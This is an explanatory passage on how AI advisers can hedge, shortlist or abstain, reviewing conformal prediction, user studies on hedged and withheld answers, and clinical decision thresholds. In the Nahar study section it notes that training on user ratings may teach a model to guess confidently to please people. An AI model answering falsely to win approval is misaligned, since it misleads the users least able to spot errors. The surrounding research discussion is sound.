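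### What the guarantee means for one question

The 90% is an average over questions, so it may not hold for the one a person is asking. Suppose 80 questions in 100 are easy and their shortlists contain the truth 95% of the time, while the other 20 are hard and their shortlists contain it 70% of the time. The average is 90%, which overstates how reliable the shortlist is for anyone with a hard question. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may fail for particular groups of questions, such as those with long lists. People most need to know how far to trust the list on those questions.

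Like recalibration, conformal prediction can fail when the new question is unlike the old ones. If the bus company changes its timetable, the guarantee no longer holds, though the shortlist looks the same. Even when nothing has changed, the guarantee is an average over all the sets of 99 questions the designer could have collected. For any one set, the true rate is usually within about three percentage points of 90%.

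The shortlist also leaves out how likely each entry is. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that how a person should best use such a set is not well defined. For a guest who can easily reach the stop by 11:10, "11:10 or 11:25" is enough. A guest who can't get there before 11:20 needs to know the chance that the bus leaves at 11:25, and the list would look the same whether that chance was 25% or 45%. Printing a percentage beside each entry would help, provided somebody has recalibrated the percentages.

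There is also no special reason to use a 90% target. The person in the earlier example needs 30 minutes to find an answer and 6 to check a suggestion. Suppose an adviser has candidates with probabilities of 50%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and the remaining 15% is spread over many others with about 1% each.

| Reply | Average time to the right answer |
|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 30 minutes |
| The best guess only | 21 minutes |
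| The first four candidates, in order | 16.5 minutes |

The fourth candidate belongs on the list despite its 5% chance of being right, because the person checks it only if the first three have failed, and by then its chance is one in four. A fifth would have a chance of about 7% by its turn, and checking it would take 6 minutes and save 2 on average. The best list therefore has four candidates and contains the right answer 85% of the time. Raising that to 90% would take at least five more candidates and waste the person's time.

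### Rewriting a claim until it is safe

A shortlist becomes unwieldy when there are dozens of candidates. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, replace it with a vaguer sentence that covers them. Their system asks a language model the same question 100 times and groups answers with the same meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds the groups closest in meaning to make larger and larger sets. For each set, a second model then writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and nothing outside it.

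To choose among these claims, the researchers set how many of the 100 sampled answers a claim must cover. They test different settings on questions with known answers and keep those whose error rate is provably low enough, using a method related to conformal prediction that still works if the claims don't nest perfectly. When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model first answered Kiev, which was wrong. A vaguer claim about a city "in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, but "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was right.

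On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, this method produced more true answers than abstaining did at a comparable degree of caution. Abstaining raised accuracy by answering only a few questions, whereas this method answered all of them. With vague enough claims, the small model Llama 3 8B produced a higher share of true answers than the much stronger GPT-4o. But that comparison favors vague answers, because the grader accepts any relevant claim consistent with the truth. By a separate measure, the answers became steadily less informative as the claims grew safer.

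The researchers' example shows how much a coarse answer can leave out. When asked repeatedly for the largest US city, the model gives Los Angeles, New York and Chicago, and the system's final answer is "a coastal city". "Los Angeles or New York" covers the same two candidates and is far more useful. It is also clearly a hedge, while a reader who sees "a coastal city" might not realise that the model had produced specific cities. A coarser answer is better when there are too many candidates to list but they have something useful in common, such as being years in the same decade.

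### Do shortlists help people decide?

Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photo that appeared for about a fifth of a second, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Some people had no help, some always saw a model's three most likely answers, and others saw a conformal shortlist, which varied in length. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often, and told people how often that was.

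The middle columns of the table show how much more accurate people were with the conformal lists, measured in standard deviations of individual scores.

| Task | Average length of conformal list | Gain over no help | Gain over lists of three | Model's first choice right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
| Names | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

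All six gains were statistically significant. On the emotions task, people scored 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with lists of three. When the researchers used a less efficient procedure that made the conformal lists slightly longer (2.77 entries on average), the score fell to 56.9%. The lists did not consistently save time.

The trial is good evidence that a list is more useful when its length reflects the model's uncertainty. It is weaker evidence that a shortlist is better than a single suggestion, because no group received single suggestions. On the emotions task, always accepting the model's first choice would have scored 67.2%, eight points more than people scored with the shortlist. The model alone also did better on names, though not on objects. Much of the benefit came from lists with only one entry, which are in effect single suggestions that also show the model is confident.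 According to Cresswell and colleagues, a 2022 experiment by Babbar and co-authors compared conformal lists with single suggestions. But the experimenters had picked images that exposed the weaknesses of the single suggestion, so the result doesn't settle whether shortlists are better in general.

People in the trial could reject the whole list, and did so about as often as the stated error rate implied, but that doesn't show that they rejected the right lists. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) compared people who had to choose from a list with people who could go outside it. The 2,751 participants made 194,407 judgements about pictures, and those who had to choose from the list were more accurate.

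Forcing people to choose from the list guarantees a mistake whenever the right answer isn't on it. It can still improve accuracy if people who are free to answer off the list would more often reject a list that contains the right answer than find the right answer when the list omits it. Forcing the choice also changes the ideal length of the list. Suppose people pick correctly 90% of the time from a list of two that contains the right answer, but only 75% of the time from a list of five that does. If the list of two contains the right answer 90% of the time and the list of five 99% of the time, people will be right 81% of the time with the shorter list and 74% with the longer one. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) confirms that when lists include the right answer, people do better with shorter ones, unless the task is too easy for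 the length to matter.

An adviser in conversation can't forbid answers that aren't on its list, and often shouldn't. The people in these trials mostly judged everyday pictures and sentences. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, they saw the correct answer after every attempt, which let them learn how far to trust the lists. A doctor reading a list of possible diagnoses may know something about the patient that the system doesn't, and may wait weeks to learn which diagnosis was right.

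### Matching the form to the decision

| Form | When it suits the decision | How it goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged guess | The person must act on one answer, or can check it cheaply | The person forgets the flag and keeps the guess | Put the confidence next to the answer, and say what to do if it is wrong |
| Range | The choice depends on whether a number is above or below some limit | It is too wide to use, or too narrow to be true | Add a best guess, and set the width from a record of past errors |
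| Shortlist | The person can test the candidates or tell them apart | It is too long, or the truth isn't on it and the person stops looking | Put the likeliest first, stop when another check costs more than it saves, and state the chance that none is right |
| Coarser answer | The broad fact is enough, or the candidates are too many to list | It hides what is missing and may not look like a hedge | Say which detail is uncertain, and add the best guess at it |

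## What people do with a hedge and with silence

The guest at the party has usually taken "70%" to mean 70% and has had a sensible plan to fall back on after "I don't know". Real people do both less reliably. Experiments on how they respond measure their satisfaction with a reply, their trust in whoever gave it, and the quality of their decisions afterwards. People can dislike a reply that improves their decisions, and they can prefer a false answer to none.

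Most of the experiments compare either hedging or abstaining with giving an unhedged answer. They can show that either one has an effect, but not which serves the person asking better. Two experiments compare hedging with abstaining directly, one using photographs of wildlife and the other short biographies.

### Spotting animals with and without a doubtful guess

Motion-triggered cameras photograph wildlife in the Serengeti, but about seven in ten pictures show no animal because heat or wind set off the camera. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, designed a system in which an AI model sorts the pictures but defers to a person on about 1%. They showed 80 of these difficult pictures to each of 198 people and asked whether an animal was present. Each person saw 20 pictures with each message in the table.

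| Message with the picture | Form of reply | Pictures judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | No adviser | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | Abstention | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | Bare answer | about 56.5% |
| The model deferred, but this is its prediction | Hedged answer | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from the averages the researchers report. Accuracy averaged 57.8% when people saw a prediction and 60.2% when they didn't, a statistically significant difference. People were therefore more accurate with the hedge than with the bare prediction, but about three percentage points less accurate than when they were told only that the model had deferred.

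Bondi and colleagues think that when people knew the model had deferred, they realised the picture was hard and concentrated more. They suggest that future studies record how long people take, which would help to test this.

Their explanation of why the predictions did harm has more evidence behind it. People and the model tended to make mistakes on the same pictures. People who saw no prediction were right on 66.3% of the pictures the model got right, but on only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is about chance. Most people already agreed with the model when it was right, so its prediction could correct few of them, and accuracy on those pictures rose by 5.1 points compared with no message. More people disagreed with the model when it was wrong, so its prediction could mislead more of them, and accuracy fell by 8.7 points, to 41.9%. People were also more likely to follow the model when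 they were unsure of their own judgement.

The experiment has a serious limit as a test of hedging. The researchers chose the pictures so that the model was right on exactly half of them, with equal numbers of each kind of right and wrong prediction. When the model predicted an animal, the chance of an animal was therefore still 50%. Such a guess could not help anyone, however well they used it. Judging by the accuracy figures, people were right about 60% of the time when they disagreed with the model, so they would have done best never to change their minds.

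The participants had little reason to suspect this. The model had been right on nine of their ten practice examples. Nobody told them that it had deferred on all 80 pictures, so on half of them a very doubtful picture looked like any other. Even the hedged message gave no percentage. The experiment therefore shows that a worthless guess can do harm when people have learned to trust its source, but it did not test the effect of a guess with an accurate "50%" attached.

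More accurate predictions might have helped. Before the researchers balanced the sample, the model was right on 57.7% of the pictures on which it deferred. If people's accuracy rose 5.1 points when the model was right and fell 8.7 points when it was wrong, showing a bare prediction would beat showing no message only if the model was right more than 63% of the time. At 57.7%, the prediction would still have lowered accuracy, though by less than a point. This is a rough estimate, since people might follow a more accurate model more often.

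Silence also did these people little harm, because they could see the picture and judge it for themselves. Someone asking a chatbot for a date may have no comparable evidence to judge from. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their results to hold for every dataset, use or level of expertise. Two experts on the Serengeti pictures who took the same test also did better when they knew that the model had deferred, but the effects of the messages combined slightly differently.

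### Flagging, cutting or blurring doubtful details

In the biography experiment, abstaining meant leaving out the doubtful parts of an answer and giving the rest. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, asked 148 IBM employees to imagine they were journalists using AI-written biographies of little-known people. About 43% of the facts in the original biographies were wrong. Each employee read four biographies, all in the same one of the five versions below, and judged whether a statement about each person was correct. They could check Wikipedia through a link.

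| Version of the biography | Form of reply | Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1 to 5) | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Bare answer | 3.22 | 78% |
| Wrong details highlighted in orange | Hedge that marks the doubtful parts | 3.23 | 66% |
| Right details highlighted in blue | Hedge that marks the reliable parts | 3.31 | 78% |
| Wrong details cut and replaced by "[..]" | Partial abstention | 3.87 | 86% |
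| Wrong details made vague | Coarser answer | 3.87 | 90% |

In one example, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". Readers trusted the vague and the cut versions significantly more than the other three. Readers of either version also judged statements significantly better than readers who saw the wrong details in orange, but not significantly better than readers of the unchanged text.

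The poor result for the orange highlights is surprising, because readers could have got every question right by rejecting whatever was in orange. These readers opened the Wikipedia link on 37% of tasks, compared with 56% to 60% in the other groups. The highlights may have replaced checking, as a hedge can when it ends someone's search, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The experiment favored cutting more than real use would, because people had already checked every fact, so the cuts removed all the errors and nothing else. A system relying on its own confidence would cut some true details and leave some false ones. Participants also had to judge only whether a given statement was true. Someone who needed to know the year of the move would have learned nothing from "[..]" but would have got the decade from the vague version.

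The comparison of those two versions is the most useful for choosing between a hedge and silence. Readers trusted the vague version as much as the cut version and made at least as many correct judgements with it, and it kept more information. They also gave the lowest average rating (2.97 out of 5) for their own understanding of when the AI might be wrong, but the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

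### What people hear in "I'm not sure"

A calibrated adviser can still mislead people by choosing the wrong phrase. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer depending on its opening words. It compares these phrases only with one another, not with giving no answer.

| Opening words | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
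| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Hardly anybody relied on an answer that began "I'm not 100% sure", even though someone who is 99% sure can truthfully say that. This is probably partly because of the word "maybe". The percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase probably had about 25 ratings. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be chance, but the gap between 4% and 52% is not.

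A hedge can lose nearly all its value if the wording expresses too much doubt. In the original bus example, a friend who was 90% sure the bus was coming saved the guest £14 by saying so. If the friend says "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's coming" and only 4% of guests rely on that, the average saving falls to 56p. This matters for chatbots because "I'm not sure", "not completely sure" and "not 100% sure" were among the phrases that chat models in the study used most often to express doubt.

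Models more often have the opposite problem, giving answers that sound more reliable than they are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, asked how likely each answer was to be right, and compared these estimates with the models' own confidence. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. For people who read the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

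The researchers then had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever their actual confidence. Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, readers were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers. This was a reanalysis rather than a new trial, but it suggests that three levels of wording can convey much of a model's information about its own reliability.

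Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't always help, because people may have no better one. On the multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues also asked people to choose an answer after seeing the model's. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A hedge would have been more useful if they could have looked the answer up or left the question blank. The experiment compared hedged answers with unhedged ones and had no condition in which the model abstained.

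*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which hedging led to better decisions. The 404 participants answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine and some without. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often, and answered more accurately. The gain seems to have come from accepting fewer of the AI's wrong answers, although people still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

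The people who worked without the AI do not quite show how people respond when an AI declines to answer. They never expected an answer, so they had no abstention to interpret and no reason to think a question was especially hard. The experiment is good evidence that a hedged answer can be better than an unhedged one, but it does not show whether "I don't know" would have been better still.

Explanations can undo some of the benefit of a hedge. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the reply gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. This experiment did not compare hedging with silence either, but it suggests that readers gain more from something they can check than from further explanation.

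### Numbers, ranges and dislike of doubt

Weather forecasting is closer to the bus example. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to act as the manager of a road maintenance company and decide whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Some people saw only a forecast temperature, while others also saw the probability of freezing.

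People who saw the probability made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt the roads did not improve decisions on its own, but people did best when they had both the advice and the probability. Everybody received a forecast, so the comparison is again between a hedge and a bare answer. The result supports replies such as "About 70%, so ring before you rely on it".

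What the adviser sounds unsure about may partly explain why trust rose here but fell in the study by Kim and colleagues. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons found that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a probability or a range, or who said that one result was more likely than another. This study, too, compared kinds of advice and did not include advisers who declined to give any.

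"There's a 70% chance that the bus is running" describes the bus, while "I'm not sure, but I think it's running" draws attention to the friend's limited knowledge. The percentage is more precise and makes a better impression, but the results with "I'm not sure, but..." suggest that the second wording may be better at stopping people from accepting a wrong answer. The choice therefore depends on whether the asker is more likely to trust the answer too much or too little.

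### Why people prefer a false answer to none

Users' satisfaction ratings contradict the assumption behind *AA-Omniscience* that people prefer no answer to a wrong one. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people in the United States to rate an AI's replies to 18 questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. Some people saw nine true answers and nine false ones. For others, the AI declined to answer two or four of the questions, and its remaining answers were split evenly between true and false.

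On a scale from 1 to 5, people's satisfaction averaged about 3.8 for true answers, 3.0 for false ones, and between 1.2 and 1.9 when the reply was "I'm unable to answer that question." They rated false answers as less accurate than true ones, at about 3.1 compared with 3.9, but were still much more satisfied with them than with no answer.

Giving a reason helped when the AI rarely declined. When it declined twice, explaining that it had found too little or conflicting information raised satisfaction with those replies from 1.23 to 1.91. When it declined four times, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. A reason may help because a bare "unable" leaves people guessing whether the AI lacks the knowledge or has a rule against answering. Even 1.91 was well below the rating for a false answer.

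People whose AI had declined some questions gave it about the same combined ratings for competence, trustworthiness and usefulness as people whose AI had always answered. The exception was people who showed a strong dislike of uncertainty on a questionnaire. They gave the AI that always answered ratings about 0.4 points higher than the others, and were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. A company whose AI answered every question to please these users would be giving more false answers to people who are worse at spotting them.

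People also didn't find the AI's remaining answers more accurate when it had declined others. Half of its answers were false however often it declined, so they had no good reason to trust the rest more. They may also not realise that an adviser who declines some questions should be more reliable on the ones it answers.

The experiment compared silence with bare answers, both true and false, but did not test hedged ones. Participants rated the responses without having to act on them, so a false answer did them no harm. The questions, such as whether tap water is safe to drink, may also have made silence look unusually unhelpful. The results show what people like to receive. Companies use human preferences to train chatbots, and Nahar and colleagues warn that training a model on such ratings may teach it to guess.

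### When silence makes people listen later

Silence can also affect how people treat the next piece of advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. People chose an option, saw the AI's message, and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had chosen well.

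The AI advised one group on every decision but showed the other group "No advice available" on two decisions in the middle. The researchers had told this second group that the AI would advise when its input was judged useful, but they picked the two decisions at random. On the last two decisions, both groups received advice, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

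| People's view of their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI abstained twice |
|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant, but the fall among people with lower self-rated skill was not significant on its own. That group was about three times as large as the other, so its fall nearly cancels out the other group's rise in the overall average. A company that looked only at that average would conclude that abstaining made no difference.

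The self-rated experts who always received advice seem to have grown tired of it. When their first choice was poor, their acceptance of the AI's correction fell from 57% early in the experiment to 41% later. Among self-rated experts whose AI abstained, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. This second group also reported that dealing with the advice took less mental effort, while participants who did not rate themselves as experts reported no difference. How skilled people thought they were predicted their reaction to abstention, but their actual accuracy did not.

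Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to this saving in effort, but they estimate that it explains only about 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which experts' acceptance rose. They also measured effort only at the end. In the two cases where the other AI abstained, the AI that always advised recommended another good option, even to people who had already chosen well, which might have annoyed confident people. The researchers checked for this and found that experts who had faced more disagreement from the AI were no less likely to accept advice later.

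Accepting more advice helped here only because the advice was always sound. In an exploratory analysis, abstention had a more positive effect on the final choices of self-rated experts than on everyone else's. But each abstention had also withheld sound advice earlier, which could have helped anyone who had chosen badly. A system that abstained when it was likely to be wrong would withhold good advice less often, and might gain more trust over time. The experiment included no hedged advice, so it can't show whether a brief "low confidence" label would have spared the experts as much effort while still helping the others.

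### Satisfaction, trust and good decisions

| Study | What it compares | Satisfaction or trust | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bondi and colleagues | Hedge, silence and bare answer | Not the focus | Best after announced silence |
| Do and Geyer | Hedges, partial silence and bare answer | More trust after cut or vague text | Better after cut or vague text than after orange highlights |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Hedge and bare answer | Readers' confidence follows the wording | People mostly keep the model's answer |
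| Kim and colleagues | Hedge and bare answer | Less confidence in the system | Better after a first-person hedge |
| Nahar and colleagues | Silence and bare answer | Least satisfaction with silence, same overall rating of the system | Not tested |
| Wolczynski and colleagues | Silence and bare answer | Less mental effort for self-rated experts | Experts accept more advice later, others tend to accept less |

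More trust helps the person asking only if the answers are reliable enough to justify it. Cutting errors from a biography made the text more accurate, so readers were right to trust it more. Hiding doubts about a wrong answer could also raise trust, but it would make decisions worse. In the medical experiment, the hedge lowered people's confidence in the system but still left them better off.

Satisfaction is an even weaker guide, because people usually rate a reply before they learn its consequences. A guest who hears a confident "yes" will be pleased with the friend until the bus fails to come. A rating taken the next morning would be fairer, but it would still miss the nights when the guest took a taxi because the friend gave no answer, although a bus was running. To compare hedging with silence properly, an experiment would have to give people a decision, let them use their normal alternatives,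 and measure what they gained or lost.

### Wording a hedge or an abstention

An adviser should say how likely the answer is to be right, as in "I'm 90% sure it's coming", and not just admit that it could be wrong. Where a percentage would sound odd, people can act on the difference between "I'm fairly sure" and "I'm not sure, but" if the adviser uses each for a different level of confidence.

The doubt should come before the answer, with little explanation after it. A long argument for a doubtful answer makes people believe it more without helping them judge it. A link or a phone number is shorter and lets them check the answer. "I'm not sure, but I think it's ten past eleven. The night line can confirm it" is better than three sentences about how bus companies plan timetables.

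If only one detail is doubtful, the adviser can state that detail less precisely and leave the rest alone. The vague biographies did this well, but they did not show readers what was missing. "She moved abroad in the 1950s, though I'm not sure of the year or the city" would fix that with a few extra words. Do and Geyer did not test this combination, and readers might trust it less than the vague version.

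When an adviser's guess is no better than the person's own judgement, it is safer to withhold the guess and say so. An adviser who says "I can't tell whether there's an animal in this one, so look closely" warns people that the case is hard without pushing them towards a wrong answer. If people can't judge the question themselves, a weak guess may still be worth having, provided the adviser says honestly how likely it is to be right.

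An adviser who declines to answer should also give the reason and offer whatever they do know. Do and Geyer describe earlier work by Wester and co-authors in which people found it less frustrating when a chatbot said what it could discuss instead of simply declining. For example, an adviser could say, "I couldn't find tonight's timetable, so I can't give you a time, but the last bus is never before eleven."

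People who use the same adviser every day may want a say in how often it gives advice. The finance experiment suggests that a confident user might choose "advise me only when it's likely to help", while a beginner might want advice on every decision, along with how confident the adviser is. The adviser should then follow the rule it has announced, which the AI in that experiment did not do.

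## Diagnosis support

Doctors often have to choose a treatment before anybody knows for certain what is wrong, and treating can be right even when the disease is unlikely. Suppose antibiotics are worth 4 points to a patient who has pneumonia, and cost a patient who doesn't have it 1 point in side effects. If *p* is the chance of pneumonia, treating is worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, compared with 0 for doing nothing. The doctor should therefore treat when *p* is above 20%. In general, the threshold is

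*h*/(*h* + *b*),

where *h* is the harm of treating somebody without the disease and *b* is the benefit of treating somebody who has it. This is Chow's rule again, with treatments in place of answers.

Suppose the doctor thinks the chance of pneumonia is 10%, and an AI system with access to the X-ray estimates it at 30%. If the system gives only its single most likely answer, "not pneumonia", it is right 70% of the time, and the doctor withholds the antibiotics. If the system abstains, the doctor's estimate stays at 10%, and the doctor also withholds them. If the system reports "30%", the doctor treats, and the patient gains half a point on average.

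*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study set in rural Burkina Faso, gives malaria as an example of a disease with a low threshold for treatment. Malaria can kill young children, and the treatment is fairly cheap. Where malaria is common and no test is available, a fever alone is reason enough to treat a child.

### When to test first

Usually the doctor can also order a test. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how this changes the decision in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The single threshold splits into two. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test, and treat only if the result is positive.

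Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas for both. Let *d* be the share of ill people whom the test detects, *f* the share of people without the disease whom it wrongly flags, and *c* the cost of the test, including any risk to the patient. Then:

- lower threshold = (*hf* + *c*) / (*hf* + *bd*)
- upper threshold = (*h*(1 − *f*) − *c*) / (*h*(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *d*)).

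At the lower threshold, the benefit of finding cases equals the harm from false alarms plus the burden of the test itself. At the upper threshold, the benefit of preventing needless treatment equals the harm from missed cases plus that burden. For a pneumonia test that detects 90% of cases, wrongly flags 20% of other patients and has a burden of 0.1 points, the thresholds are about an 8% and a 58% chance of pneumonia. The table shows the average value of each choice.

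| Chance of pneumonia | Do nothing | Treat now | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −0.75 | −0.11 |
| 10% | 0 | −0.50 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 70% | 0 | 2.50 | 2.36 |

The test can't change the decision if the chance before testing is 5% or 70%. A positive result would raise the 5% chance only to 19%, which is still too low to treat, and a negative result would lower the 70% chance only to 23%, at which the doctor would still treat.

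The AI system's estimate therefore only has to put the patient in the right band. A doctor who puts the chance of pneumonia at 10% will order this test whether the system reports 30%, reports 50% or abstains. A doctor who puts it at 5% would send the patient home, so hearing "30%" is worth 0.84 points on average. Even "pneumonia is possible, so test for it" would be enough. But if ordering the test subtracted 0.5 points from the score, the band for testing would run only from 18% to 25%, and a vague phrase would be much less useful.

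Test results can also be too coarse. Many tests measure a quantity on a scale, but the usual formulas assume that the result is either positive or negative. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this assumption leads to too little testing. The best cut-off for a positive result depends on how likely the disease was before the test, and a doctor can adjust the cut-off only if the laboratory reports the measurement itself.

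The thresholds also vary between patients. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment does more harm to a severely ill patient than to a mildly ill one, and that there is no agreed way to set the threshold. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write that doctors have not used the model widely, partly because its thresholds seem implausibly far from the ones they act on. Their revised version lets patients decide how much weight to give the harms of treatment.

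Suppose antibiotics' side effects take 1 point from a patient, whether or not the patient has pneumonia, and treating pneumonia adds 5. This patient loses 1 point if treated without the disease and gains 4 if treated with it, so treatment is worthwhile when the chance of pneumonia is above 20%. A second patient, who minds the side effects twice as much, loses 2 points or gains 3, which raises the threshold to 40%. If no test is available, a 30% chance of pneumonia justifies antibiotics for the first patient but not for the second. Giving both patients the 30% estimate helps each of them decide, whereas recommending treatment to both would be wrong for the second.

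### Hiding an AI system's doubtful predictions

Some designers of medical AI want systems to withhold the predictions most likely to mislead. They usually evaluate this by simulation, assuming that clinicians who see no prediction will decide as they would have without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states.

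The researchers used 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, a condition that leaves patients short of breath. It has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none. An AI model scored each cause from 0 to 100 for each patient, for a total of 135 predictions. Clinicians judged how likely each cause was and decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure or steroids for COPD.

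All 259 clinicians began with three cases without AI. On six further cases, 125 of them saw all of the model's scores. The other 134 saw the same scores except for 28 of the 135 predictions, which the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. For those 28, they saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of a score. Before continuing, they had to confirm that the message did not mean the model had ruled the condition out.

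The table covers only those 28 predictions.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnoses that were right | 63% | 53% | 62% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to about its original level. But clinicians still missed needed treatments as often as when they saw the predictions, and significantly more often than without AI. The fall in overall treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant.

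Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons for the missed treatments. Some clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that the message did not mean this. The causes with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia could easily treat the heart failure and overlook the pneumonia. In the wildlife experiment, where telling people that a prediction had been withheld worked best, the model made only one prediction per picture, so no other prediction could draw attention away.

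Missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool, but only from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. Clinicians may learn from experience what a deferral means, but the researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included a larger share of physicians.

The results for diagnosis are less worrying than those for treatment. Diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, recovered almost completely when they withheld the predictions. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% without AI to 46%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

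The system that withheld some predictions also did well overall. On the 107 predictions that both AI groups saw, the model was right 91% of the time. Treatment accuracy on these was 76% without AI, 81% for clinicians who saw every prediction, and 83% for those whose system withheld some. Counting all 135 predictions equally, the three figures are about 73%, 75% and 77%.

Those averages weight every mistake equally. With the pneumonia payoffs, a missed treatment loses 4 points and an unneeded one loses 1. On the 28 predictions, withholding then scores about 0.44 points lower than using no AI for each condition the patient has. Withholding still scores better than showing the predictions unless more than about 78% of the conditions in question are present.

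The experiment shows that withholding a prediction can affect clinicians' decisions. It doesn't show that a hedge would have been better, because no group saw the same predictions marked as doubtful. These predictions would also have been a strange test of hedging, because the researchers chose them knowing the true diagnoses, and only about 11% were right. An honest label would have been "almost certainly wrong", and since each prediction was in effect a yes or a no, clinicians could have reversed it and been right about 89% of the time. A real system can't identify such predictions from its own confidence. If it is well calibrated, the predictions it withholds will mostly be close calls that are right a little more than half the time.

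The clinicians who were shown all the predictions saw them as scores rather than probabilities. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 50 marked the model's threshold for classifying a disease as present, which is not the same as a 50% chance. A doctor who wants to treat when the chance of disease is above 20% can't tell which score corresponds to that chance. A direct test of hedging would show uncertain predictions to one group of clinicians as calibrated percentages and withhold them from another.

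### Lists of possible diagnoses

Doctors already hedge among themselves by writing a *differential diagnosis*, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AMIE, a Google language model designed for diagnostic reasoning, could improve these lists. Two of the 20 participating clinicians read each of 302 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each wrote a list unaided. One then revised their list using search engines and standard references, while the other could also question AMIE.

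| Who made the list | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.4% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.7% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

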